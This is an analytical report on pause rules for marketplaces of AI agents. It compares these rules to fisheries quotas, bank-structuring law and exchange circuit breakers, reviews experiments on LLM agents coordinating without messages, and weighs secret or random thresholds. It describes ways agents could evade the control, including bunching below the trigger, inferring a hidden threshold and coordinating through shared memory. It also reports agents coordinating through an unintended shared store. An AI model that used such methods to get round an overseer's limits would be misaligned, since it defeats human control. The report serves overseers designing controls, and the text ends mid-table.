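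Fishing fleets that share a catch limit can face the free-rider problem. A net set for one species often brings up others, called bycatch. *Regulation of fisheries bycatch with common-pool output quotas* (Abbott and Wilen, 2009) describes a common system in which biologists set one limit for the wanted species and another for the bycatch, and the season closes for the whole fleet when the catch reaches either limit. A crew that avoids bycatch helps keep the season open for everyone but bears the cost itself. In *Bycatch Quotas, Risk Pools, and Cooperation in the Pacific Whiting Fishery*, Holland and Martin explain that before 2011, boats in that US fishery had only weak incentives to avoid bycatch because they shared one cap. They add that shared caps can set off a race to fish before the season closes, which can raise the rate of bycatch.

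From 2011, some boats in the whiting fishery had their own quotas, while others joined risk pools, whose members share their quotas and agree on rules for avoiding bycatch. A boat with its own quota is in much the same position as the French firm with 49 employees.

In the running example, the problem depends on how many agents have the same goal. If the total has its usual standard deviation of 1,000, one more action raises the chance of a pause by at most 0.04 percentage points. For a single agent that counts only its own loss of 20, the expected loss is at most 0.008, compared with a gain of 1. For an owner of several agents that would each lose 20, the expected loss grows with the number of agents, but it can't exceed 1 until the owner has about 126. An owner with fewer has no reason to restrain them, however close the total is to 10,000.

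If all 1,000 agents have a common goal, their combined loss from a pause is 20,000. Their best plan is to aim for an average of about 7,960 actions and accept a pause in about 2 percent of hours. That average is almost the same as the running example's original 8,000, so an overseer might see nothing unusual even though the agents were giving up a third of what they wanted to do. If they could reduce the standard deviation to 32, they would aim for about 9,895. Bunching close to the threshold therefore requires accurate control as well as a common goal.

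Ownership is only a rough guide to whether agents share a goal. A company might judge each of its agents by the tasks that agent completes, which would give them separate goals despite their common owner. At the other extreme, one program might schedule every action for a whole fleet. It could stop at 10,000, much as the depositor stops at $9,900, and the agents wouldn't need to coordinate.

The experiments by de Kwaadsteniet and colleagues suggest that goals matter most when there is no obvious equal share. Before the game, they classified students by whether they preferred to maximise the joint outcome or their own. When students knew that five people were sharing the pool, both kinds asked for about the same amount. When the group could have anywhere from two to eight members, the cooperative students asked for 73 coins on average and the others for 100 (85 and 123 in the second experiment).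 The cooperative students seemed to hold back because they wanted to maximise the group's earnings, but their average requests were still above the safest amount, about 60 coins, which all members of a group of eight could have taken without exceeding the pool.

Hiding the number of agents might therefore make a group with separate goals more likely to exceed the trigger and a group with a common goal more cautious. An overseer who wanted fewer pauses might welcome that caution, but an overseer who relied on the total to warn of danger might not.

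### Obeying a limit and avoiding a pause

Suppose an overseer publishes the limit of 10,000 and asks owners to respect it. In one marketplace, a single owner runs all the agents and tells them to stop at 9,900. In another marketplace with the same rule, the owner gives no such instruction, but the agents want to avoid a pause and work out that they should stop at 9,900. The hourly totals could be identical. The agents in the first marketplace are doing what the overseer asked, and those in the second may be too, depending on what the rule is for.

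US law on structuring deals with this by making the offence depend on purpose. It is an offence for a shopkeeper to deposit $9,900 "for the purpose of evading" the report, but not to deposit that amount because it was the day's takings. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court also required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, as the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring* explains. Congress soon removed that requirement, but prosecutors must still prove the purpose.

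How a deposit came about can sometimes show that the depositor meant to avoid a report. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, describes a man who handed a teller two stacks of $10,000, then took $100 back from each when the teller began to prepare the report. The amount he deposited proved little by itself, but reducing it at that point was hard to explain in any other way.

An overseer can look for similar evidence of what agents did when they learned of the rule. The agents' instructions may show that an owner set the limit. Records can show whether the agents dropped the missing actions, delayed them until the next hour or moved them to a system that the total leaves out. Even moving them doesn't prove evasion, because an owner might have had an ordinary reason for using the other system.

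Totals can also bunch below 10,000 because a payment service can't handle any more, or because normal demand is about that high. Statistical tests can help show whether the bunching is real, but not why it occurs. If the agents belong to many small owners with separate goals, repeated totals just under the limit do suggest that something is coordinating them, since they would have little reason to hold back on their own. A live display or a shared instruction to obey the limit could do this.

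The agents' reason for holding back matters more to an overseer deciding whether to penalise an owner than to whether the rule still works. If the total is only a sign of danger, agents that keep it at 9,900 out of obedience weaken that sign just as much as agents that do so to avoid a pause, because a dangerous hour and a harmless one may then produce the same count.

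## What experiments show about AI agents coordinating without messages

A rush only requires agents to make the same choice at about the same time. Staying just below a trigger can also require only a common choice, as when 1,000 agents that would otherwise take 12 actions each all take ten. But if their needs differ, some agents have to hold back more than others. Experiments suggest that today's agents often make the same choice without trying to, and have more trouble holding back or taking different roles. None of these experiments included a pause rule, and the largest group without a way to communicate had only 50 agents.

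### Making the same choice

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions with several equally good answers. To succeed, a model had to give the same answer as the others. Aharon and colleagues measured agreement with the coordination index, which is the probability that two participants picked at random gave the same answer. If n participants answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, then

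coordination index = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose ten agents choose among four options, and seven choose the first, two the second and one the third. The index is (42 + 2 + 0) / 90, or about 0.49. Random choices would give 0.25 on average.

The comparison with humans used earlier experiments on about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the instruction was simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. Their lead narrowed when the instruction was to guess a partner's answer or to coordinate. They stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham ones. They also failed consistently where the obvious answer depended on numerical common sense or on subtle cultural knowledge. (These comparisons are for seven open models, all older than today's leading ones.)

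For a pause rule, the most important result is the one from when the models were simply asked to pick, because they converged without being asked to. Agents under a pause rule could likewise all rush without trying to coordinate. A high index doesn't show whether the outcome is good, since it equals 1 whether all the agents wait or all of them rush.

More reasoning did not improve coordination, and sometimes made it worse. The model GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option listed, even though the researchers had shuffled the order.

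Agents can also fail to agree because each assumes its own convention is the obvious one. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and the other, Bob, guesses which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, but the players have not agreed what it means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If Bob has to guess what the light means, the pair earns nothing on average, so removing the wall, which guarantees 5 points, is better. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each treated its own reading as the usual one.

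Playing with a copy of itself did not reliably help a model. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 percent of cases. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so in only about 5 percent and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded with its copies because it used the light consistently. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of nine such games. Results for newer models are mixed. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

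In theory, copies of one model could avoid a rush by treating their choices as a single decision. But GPT-5.2 acted as though it and its copy had an understanding that didn't exist, which is a reason not to rely on copies coordinating this way. A written default may be safer. When Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same short statement of general coordination principles, the agents consistently removed the wall. An overseer could publish a similar default, such as working at the normal pace when unsure what others will do, though nobody seems to have tested one with a pause rule.

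### Reacting alike to the same information

Shared information can also lead agents to make the same choice at the same time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gave 16 GPT-6 Luna agents one job each and a choice between server A, which could process six jobs per round, and server B, which could process two. When the agents saw how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round, all 16 chose A. The ten that A rejected then all chose B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups.

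While the ten agents were at B, server A was idle. Every job was eventually completed, but the agents finished sooner when the researchers hid the counts, because then the agents that A had rejected mostly tried A again.

Showing agents the population's recent activity could have a similar effect under a pause rule. If 1,000 agents all hold back after a busy hour and all catch up after a quiet one, the hourly total will swing widely, and the catch-up hours may trigger pauses.

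Hiding such information does not always help. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents chose between two identical roads every day. A journey took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. When the agents had no traffic report and knew only their own recent journeys, nearly all of them still changed roads every day. This moved the crowd back and forth, and journeys averaged 96 minutes.

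A daily tip naming the previous day's less crowded road cut the average journey to 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch to that road. About 96 percent of the agents crowded onto the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent that switched alone would have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26. Few switched, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

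The size of this effect varied between models. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. Groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes, whether they saw the previous day's travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people habitually followed the report and others habitually did the opposite, which may have kept the roads balanced.

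Warning agents that others might rush before a pause would be riskier than warning them about crowded roads. In the road experiment, agents crowded together even though expecting a crowd gave them a reason to go elsewhere. Under a pause rule, an agent that expects others to rush has more reason to do the same.

Giving agents different information might help. In groups of 20, the average journey took 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and the others saw only travel times, compared with 71 minutes when no agents received the warning and 95 when all did.

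The format of the information can also affect whether agents coordinate. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents at points on a circle. At each step, an agent read a description of where the others were and chose to move forward, move back or stay. Nobody told the agents to line up, but GPT-5.4 mini agents did so in all 12 runs when the software described the positions with six summary numbers, and in no run when it listed the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle. When each move was large, Claude agents lined up in every run with the list and in none with the summary.

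The summary left out some detail, which may explain part of the difference. But individual agents also responded differently to two lists that contained the same figures under different labels. Agents in a marketplace that displays a running total might therefore react differently to "9,000 actions" than to "90 percent of the limit", and a display that keeps one company's agents from rushing could cause another's to rush.

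### Making different choices

Agents also tend to act alike when each would gain by acting differently from the others. In another test from the server study, nine agents had one last chance to complete their jobs. Server A could take six jobs and server B could take two, so the group could complete eight. A had just recovered from a failure, and an out-of-date report still listed it as unavailable, but all the agents saw a record of a successful request to A.

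Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every agent to A and completed about six jobs. If eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-thirds chance of success there but would certainly succeed at B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many requests to B (147 of 216) and completed 4.9 jobs on average. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were still waiting did not reduce crowding at A overall.

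Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's information without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs completed, out of eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different number for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
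| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol and Gemini seem to have based their choices on the numbers. Sol sent almost the same share of requests to A whether the numbers matched or not (160 and 158 of 216), so the improvement came from how its choices combined within each group. Haiku ignored the numbers but followed an explicit rule that sent agents with a number below 0.22 to B and the rest to A. Under that rule, Haiku and Sol completed 7.46 jobs on average.

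Agents in the server study wanted only to complete their own jobs. A common goal does not solve the problem, as Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari found in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026). They put agents in groups of four and asked each one, without communication, whether to participate in an activity. The target was for a third of the agents to participate, and the whole group shared a loss of

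(f − 1/3)²

where f is the fraction that participated. With four agents, f can't be exactly a third, so the best result is for one to participate.

Each agent's prompt included an identifier, a long string of digits and letters. When the four agents had different random identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had average losses of 0.041 to 0.051, close to the 0.056 expected if each agent chose at random. When all four agents had the same identifier, 91 percent of Sol's groups and 88 percent of Gemini's were unanimous. The average participation rate hardly changed, but the loss rose to about 0.2, higher than the 0.11 that would have resulted if nobody had ever participated.

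The models' choices were consistent with reading the identifier as a number and participating if it was low enough. This approach also failed when agents had different identifiers created in the same millisecond. Those identifiers began with the same digits, which made them all low, and more than 90 percent of agents participated. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the agreement caused by a shared identifier but did not eliminate it.

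A shared number, such as the reference number of a notice or the time the overseer sent it, could cause the same trouble under a pause rule. Suppose each agent in the original running example has a 20 percent chance of rushing in any hour. If the agents decide separately, about 200 rush each hour, and the chance of a pause is 8 percent. If they all base the decision on one shared number, they all rush in one hour out of five and none rush in the other four. Each agent rushes as often as before, but the hourly chance of a pause rises to about 19 percent.

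Giving each agent its own random number might therefore break up a rush, but it could also help agents with a common goal stay just below the trigger. Suppose each agent wants to take 12 actions an hour and uses private random numbers to drop each action with a probability of 17.5 percent. The total would average 9,900 with a standard deviation of about 42, so it would pass 10,000 in fewer than one hour in 100. If all the agents used the same numbers, they would drop the same actions and the total would pass 10,000 in about 35 percent of hours.

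Agents can also divide things when the situation suggests who should get what. In a game that Aharon and colleagues call the Bargaining Table, two players on a board separately decide which of them should get each disk, and both receive a penalty if they disagree. Playing against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a strategy that gives every disk to the nearest player. A pause rule offers no such cue unless the overseer or the owners assign each agent a share.

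### Holding back from a shared resource

The experiment most similar to a test of a limit on combined activity involves a shared energy reserve. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents each managed electricity for a user who also generated some of their own. Each agent had to keep its user supplied and could store energy, contribute to the reserve, draw from it or reduce consumption. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken. The reserve refilled itself, but more slowly once it had fallen below a certain level.

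Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 agents all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest refill rate, but overdrew it when demand was 10 or 20 percent above that rate. At 20 percent, the agents' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 21 percent above the fastest refill rate, so overall they hardly held back. The reserve fell below its most productive level between the fifth and seventh rounds, and the agents later had to use more fallback energy.

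All four agents had the same role, so equal cuts would have been enough. Free-riding doesn't fully explain the failure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even users who cared only about their own supply would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds, but the agents behaved as though later rounds mattered little.

But nobody had told the agents what level of use was safe or asked them to protect the reserve. A published trigger would give agents clearer information, and a pause would follow soon after they exceeded it. Agents might therefore hold back more under a pause rule than they did here.

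Pricing software has a better record of restraint, which here means keeping prices high at customers' expense. Calvano and colleagues (2020) ran simple learning algorithms as competing sellers in a simulated market. The algorithms exchanged no messages, but they learned to charge high prices and to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own. Fish and colleagues (2024) found that sellers run by language models also reached high prices without instructions to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite both studies, along with later work in which language models divided markets among themselves.

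These markets had only a few sellers, who met repeatedly and could respond to one another's prices. In a population of 1,000, agents usually can't tell which one caused a pause, so they can't retaliate. The pricing results are more relevant when three or four owners each control a large share of the agents, because each owner could notice when another stopped holding back.

### Sudden changes

A population that tends to act alike may also respond abruptly to small changes in incentives. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, had 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly choose among 16 positions. One position carried a bonus, which stood for the overseer's control. The payouts at other positions rose towards a peak some distance away. Before the runs, Qian published a prediction that the agents' average distance from the bonus position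 would change smoothly as the bonus and the peak payout varied.

The agents clustered in all 72 runs. When the bonus was larger than the peak payout, they all settled at the bonus position. When the peak payout was clearly larger, they settled at or near the peak. When the two were similar, runs with identical payouts could end at either place.

Agents in this experiment could see their neighbours' positions and earned slightly more for taking the same one, which encouraged them to cluster. One researcher ran the experiment, on only one model. Still, the pattern resembles the running example, where rushing becomes worthwhile for everyone once about 240 agents do it.

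If real populations behave like this, an overseer who slightly reduces what agents lose in a pause and sees no effect shouldn't conclude that the change was useless, because a further small reduction might stop the rush entirely. Likewise, an overseer who has tightened a rule several times without trouble could set off a rush by tightening it slightly again.

### When agents find a way to communicate

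The evidence so far suggests that today's agents could fall into a rush fairly easily but would struggle to hold their combined total just below a limit. That difficulty may disappear if agents can exchange information, and they may find ways of doing this that their owners didn't intend.

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to store notes. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation and needed the other's result. The instructions didn't mention other agents and described the store as part of the agent's own workspace. Both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment, and in 47 of 50 in a second, separately built version. When each agent had a private store instead, the two were never both right.

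GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's notes in all 50 runs when given the ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only one run without it. Under a pause rule, agents could use shared notes like these to keep a running count of their actions, even if the overseer never published the total.

The Hugging Face incident involved a much larger group, about 1,200 agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they communicated through a shared software store and divided up work, though sometimes with conflicts.

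Some of those agents also risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and staying just below a trigger can require the same kind of sacrifice. The incident doesn't show that they could have kept a total within a narrow range, since dividing up research takes less precision than sharing out 10,000 actions. But an overseer can't assume that agents won't be able to share out a total just because nobody gave them a way to send messages.

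Communication doesn't guarantee coordination, either. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested teams of agents running the same model in a simulated world where, as Abrahamsson and colleagues note, they could communicate. In the hardest setting, the best team scored only 17.5 percent for coordination. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score for basic skills but only 4.2 percent for coordination, so an agent that works well alone may still work poorly with others.

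## Keeping the threshold secret

An overseer who fears that agents will plan around the trigger level can keep it secret. The level is fixed, and the agents still know that the rule exists and what it counts. But if they don't know whether the pause comes at 9,500 actions or 10,500, they can't aim for 9,900, and they have no clear reason to hurry when the total reaches 9,400. Tomašev et al. and Reid et al. both recommend hiding this kind of detail, though neither tested the idea.

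Secrecy ought to work better against staying just below the trigger than against rushing. Agents need a good idea of the threshold to hold their total just under it. But an agent deciding whether to rush needs only p, the chance of a pause, which it can estimate from how often pauses happen. If it has seen a pause in about one hour out of 44, it knows p well enough to decide without learning that the threshold is 10,000.

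### Frankfurt and Madrid

The best natural comparison of secret and published thresholds comes from two stock exchanges. Between 2011 and 2015, Deutsche Börse's trading platform, Xetra, and the Madrid exchange interrupted trading in a stock and held a short auction when its price moved too far. Each exchange set a range around the last trade price and a wider range around the last auction price. Madrid published its ranges, but Deutsche Börse did not. Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, in *Managing Excess Volatility* (2017), compared 2,337 interruptions on Xetra with 934 in Madrid, the same set that Clapham later searched for a magnet effect.

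Prices on Xetra varied 23 percent less in the 15 minutes after an interruption than in the 15 minutes before it, and prices in Madrid varied 20 percent less. After allowing for the length of the interruption, the width of the range and market conditions, Clapham and colleagues found that disclosing the ranges made no significant difference. They suggest that traders could work out the German ranges from experience or trading data.

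They had estimated the wider range themselves, using the furthest that the price had moved from the last auction price in the 15 minutes before each interruption. In Madrid, where they knew the true figures, more than 81 percent of the estimates were within 0.25 percentage points of them. On Xetra, 65 percent of the estimates fell between 2.9 and 3.0 percent, so a trader who had worked out the range for one large German company would have had a good guess for most of the others.

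The finding about disclosure is much weaker than the one about estimation. Interruptions lasted a little over two minutes on Xetra and over five in Madrid, and Madrid's ranges were wider. Clapham and colleagues acknowledge that their disclosure variable may also reflect other differences between the exchanges. Their model also gives each stock its own baseline, and no stock moved from one exchange to the other, so the baselines already absorb any constant difference between the two, including any effect of disclosure. The estimate for disclosure therefore depends on which stocks serve as the reference, and we can learn very little from its lack of significance.

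The study also measured how prices behaved after an interruption, whereas a secret threshold is meant to change what happens before one. Clapham's later study found no rush towards the trigger levels even in Madrid, where they were published, so secrecy in Frankfurt may have had no rush to prevent. The interruptions were also too short for the comparison to show whether secrecy would help where a pause is very disruptive.

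### What exchanges disclose

Most exchanges publish their circuit breaker thresholds. In *Circuit Breakers*, Clapham, Gomber and colleagues report a 2016 survey of 44 trading venues, 38 of which had circuit breakers. Of those answering, 92 percent published both their thresholds and how they set them. Three gave only partial information, and two of these kept the thresholds secret.

They feared that traders who knew the level would trigger an interruption on purpose to stop continuous trading. This differs from the reason usually given for keeping a threshold secret from AI agents. But an owner of AI agents might also be tempted to trigger a pause if they would gain from stopping everyone else's agents. Keeping the level secret makes this harder because the owner can't tell how much extra activity it would take.

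Deutsche Börse was one of the exchanges that kept their ranges secret, but it now publishes both ranges for each stock in its trading system's reference data, according to its *Protective Mechanisms*. Its *Amendments to the Exchange Rules* provides for management to announce them. Deutsche Börse's *T7 Trading parameters* (2024) shows that it was already publishing the ranges for exchange-traded funds in 2024. Wiener Börse, the Vienna exchange, uses the same trading system. An earlier version of its *Volatility interruption* gave bands for groups of securities and withheld the exact values, but the exchange now posts the current values for every security.

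Exchanges make money from traders who like predictable rules, so their preference for openness doesn't settle whether an overseer of AI agents should disclose its threshold. Market rules can also leave room for secrecy when they limit activity rather than price. In 2025, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, proposed rules under which trading venues would have to publish their arrangements for limiting how fast members send orders, but would not have to publish the number of orders per second they allow. Like the threshold in the running example, this limit is a count of actions, although it applies to each member separately.

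### How a fixed secret wears out

Suppose the overseer in the running example keeps the threshold of 10,000 secret, but the agents can see each hour's total once the hour is over. If a pause follows an hour with 10,300 actions, the agents can infer that the threshold is below 10,300. If no pause follows an hour with 9,800 actions, they can infer that it is at least 9,800. Further pauses, and further busy hours without a pause, can narrow this range.

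The table shows how quickly this happens if the agents just do their usual work, at the original average of 8,000 actions an hour. The last two columns give medians and exclude the hours lost to pauses.

| Hours observed | Expected pauses | Busiest hour without a pause | Least busy hour with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (one day) | 0.5 | 9,630 | Probably none yet |
| 168 (one week) | 4 | 9,930 | 10,080 |
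| 672 (four weeks) | 15 | 9,980 | 10,020 |

After a week, the agents can typically locate the threshold to within about 200 actions, and after four weeks to within about 50. Agents that want to stay below the trigger need only the lower end of the range, because if the level is fixed, any total that has passed without a pause is safe to repeat. At the end of the first week, secrecy therefore keeps these agents only about 70 actions an hour below what they would do if they knew the exact figure.

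The overseer can change the threshold before agents learn it too well, but would have to do so often. To have an even chance of keeping the busiest safe hour at least 100 actions below the threshold, the overseer would need to change it about every five days. A gap of 200 would require a change roughly every two days, and a gap of 500, every 15 hours. Each new threshold would also have to be hard to predict from the old one, so the overseer would need to choose it almost at random. Moving it from 10,000 to 10,050 would achieve almost nothing, because what the agents had learned would still be nearly right.

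The overseer also has little room to move the threshold. A threshold of 9,500 would cause a false pause in one hour out of 15, while one of 10,500 would cause one in about 160 hours but miss more of the surges the rule is meant to catch. An agent that knew the usual traffic could guess, before seeing any pauses, that a sensible overseer would choose something in between. The German ranges were probably easy to estimate for a similar reason, since most of them were so close to 3 percent.

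When the pause begins also affects how much agents learn about the threshold. If it starts the moment the count passes the threshold, one pause reveals the exact level to anyone watching the count. If it starts at the end of the hour, agents learn only that the threshold is below the final total, but the overseer has to let the rest of a dangerous hour go ahead.

Hiding the total protects the secret better than hiding the level alone. Agents that see only the pauses can still estimate how often they happen, but the estimate is rough, because a week with four pauses could easily have had two or six. The protection is incomplete because agents that get busy at the same times can use their own workload to roughly estimate everyone else's, and agents that share notes can keep their own count of the total.

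Shared memory also speeds up the learning. An agent that works one hour in ten sees about 17 hours of traffic a week, but ten such agents working at different times and sharing a memory could cover the whole week. A new agent that reads this memory starts with everything the earlier ones learned. If an owner's agents work in ten marketplaces with similar traffic and the same secret level, they will learn in about 17 hours what agents in one marketplace learn in a week.

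Agents that don't share a memory may still share a base model, the trained model on which different companies build their agents. If its developer trains the next version on records of past work that include pauses, agents whose owners have never dealt with one another could all start with nearly the same estimate of the threshold. Agents would learn the threshold more slowly this way than by reading shared notes, but deleting one owner's records wouldn't remove what they had learned.

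Today's agents may not learn this well, since those Lin and colleagues tested were poor at predicting even their own budgets. But an owner can do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet and write the answer into the agents' instructions, so the overseer shouldn't rely on the agents' weakness to keep the threshold secret.

### When not knowing makes agents rush sooner

Keeping the threshold secret can make a rush more likely while the secret lasts. In the running example, agents that knew the threshold was 10,000 and could forecast the hour's total with a standard deviation of 500 had reason to rush once the forecast passed about 9,360. Suppose instead they know only that the threshold is probably near 10,000, with a standard deviation of 500 around that guess. The two uncertainties together have a standard deviation of about 707, so the chance of a pause reaches 10 percent, the break-even point when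 c = 1 and L = 10, at a forecast of about 9,090. Rushing is then worthwhile in about 10 percent of hours, compared with nearly 6 percent when the agents know the threshold.

This happens because even a small chance of a pause is enough to make these agents rush, and when they are uncertain about the threshold, they face that chance further from its true level. If the loss from a pause were less than twice the loss from haste, agents would wait until a pause was more likely than not, and secrecy would make them rush later. Hiding the threshold therefore helps least when the pause loss, L, is large, which is when an overseer has most reason to worry about a rush. An overseer who wants secrecy should probably reduce L first.

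*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) is a theoretical paper that describes a related problem with rules for classifying people, such as a lender's rule for approving loans. Applicants can change some of what the lender sees, with some money or effort. If they know the rule, the lender can predict how they will respond and design the rule to allow for it. If the lender hides the rule, applicants try to infer it from other people's results. They then respond to a guess that may be wrong, so the lender's prediction can be wrong too. Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the lender's errors the price of opacity, and they give conditions under which the lender would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

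The overseer of a pause rule faces a similar difficulty, although a pause rule isn't a loan decision and their result doesn't cover a group judged by its total. An overseer who publishes a threshold of 10,000 can work out that agents will start to rush at about 9,360 and set the level to allow for it. To make the same adjustment with a secret threshold, the overseer has to know what the agents believe the threshold to be.

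### Tax audits and secret keys

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has for decades kept secret a formula it uses to score tax returns. The score helps it decide which returns to audit, and a taxpayer who knew the formula could adjust a return until the score was low enough to make an audit unlikely. Congress amended the law in 1981 so that the IRS can refuse to release its selection standards if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

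Taxpayers have far less evidence to learn from than agents under a pause rule. Most people file one return a year and are rarely audited, and any of many entries on the return could have caused an audit. The score is also only part of the decision, since IRS staff review returns before choosing which to audit. In the running example, a single number determines whether there is a pause, and a thousand agents see the result and get new evidence every hour.

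Security engineers are also wary of relying on a secret design, because it is hard to replace once it leaks and outsiders can't find its faults while it is hidden. They widely apply a principle from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtained the whole system, as long as the key stayed secret. An overseer could follow this principle by publishing the measure, window, scope and length of the pause, and keeping only the threshold secret.

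The threshold would be a poor key, however, because the overseer has perhaps a thousand sensible values to choose from, and every hour of ordinary use reveals a little more about the one chosen. A good key is picked at random from so many possibilities that nobody can guess it, and using it normally reveals nothing about it.

Agents take longer to work out a secret threshold if normal activity rarely approaches it. With a secret level of 11,000 in the running example, the busiest hour of a typical week without a pause would be about 450 actions below the threshold, compared with 70 for a level of 10,000. In four weeks, the agents would see about one pause instead of 15. Secrecy is therefore more practical for an emergency level, far above normal traffic, than for one that stops work every few days. Even an emergency level won't stay secret indefinitely, because each unusually busy hour that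 passes without a pause shows the agents that a higher total is safe.

### Honest owners and outside scrutiny

Secrecy also makes it harder for owners who aren't trying to get round the rule to help prevent a pause. Suppose an owner has 600 payments to make by the end of the day. If the overseer publishes the threshold and a running total, the owner can make the payments when the hour's total is heading for 8,500 actions and wait when it is heading for 9,700. Without the threshold, a cautious owner may delay payments even when there is plenty of room, while a less cautious one may add 600 actions to the 9,700 and trigger a two-hour pause for all 1,000 agents.

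Trading firms have made a similar case to regulators. In a letter about ESMA's proposals, two of their associations, FIA and FIA EPTA, supported exchanges disclosing more about the types of circuit breaker they use, how they calibrate them and when the breakers take effect. Firms have an interest in knowing as much as possible, whether for honest reasons or not, but a firm that has to test its software against a trading halt needs to know when the halt would occur.

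A secret threshold is also hard to challenge. An owner whose agents lose two hours of work to a pause can't check that the total crossed the threshold, or that the overseer didn't lower the threshold to stop a competitor. Outside researchers can't tell whether the threshold was sensible or how many pauses were false alarms.

The usual reply is that auditors can see thresholds that are hidden from agents. ESMA's proposal partly works this way. Exchanges would publish a general account of their circuit breakers, including the minimum length of a halt, and give regulators a yearly report on how they set them. They would also have to keep records and be able to justify their thresholds. ESMA had first wanted exchanges to publish information every year on when their breakers had triggered. It dropped this after several respondents objected, some because traders might use the details to manipulate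 the market, and asked for a description in the report to regulators instead.

An auditor can confirm that a threshold was reasonable and that the overseer applied it to everyone, but this doesn't help an owner schedule payments. The overseer could give owners some assurance later by publishing each threshold once it is no longer in use. To prove that nobody had altered the threshold in the meantime, the overseer could combine it with a long random string and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the two in advance. Anyone could check the fingerprint when the overseer released the threshold and the string. Publishing old thresholds is safe only if they reveal little about new ones, so an overseer who never changes the threshold can't use this method.

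Sharing the threshold with auditors also creates more places it can leak from. If a company runs its own agents, the threshold may be stored in a settings file or an audit report on the same network where the agents work. An agent that searches company documents as part of its job could come across it without trying to evade anything, and the overseer might not find out.

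## Drawing the threshold at random

A fixed secret threshold becomes easier to estimate over time because agents learn more about it from every busy hour. The overseer can avoid this by drawing a new threshold for each period. In the running example, the overseer might publish the whole rule, including that each hour's threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 9,000 to 11,000, and keep secret only the number drawn for the current hour. An agent that has watched the marketplace for a year then can't predict the next threshold any better than one that has only read the rule.

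The system has to draw a new threshold at least as often as the action count restarts. If it drew only once a day, agents that took 9,700 actions in an hour without triggering a pause would know that 9,700 was safe until midnight. If it draws every hour, a new threshold applies by the time they learn this. Hourly draws also limit the damage from a leak, because an agent that finds the current threshold in a settings file can use it for an hour at most.

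### A rush becomes easier to start

Drawing the threshold at random from between 9,000 and 11,000 raises the rate of false pauses from 2.3 percent of hours to an average of 4.1 percent, even though the range is centred on the old threshold of 10,000. Hours with a total between 9,000 and 10,000 are far more common than hours with a total between 10,000 and 11,000, so draws below 10,000 add more false pauses than draws above it prevent. A threshold of 9,000 would cause a pause in 16 percent of hours, and one of 11,000 in about 0.1 percent.

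As before, with c = 1 and L = 10, rushing pays once p, the chance of a pause, exceeds 0.1.

| Agents that rush | Average total | p with threshold fixed at 10,000 | p with random threshold |
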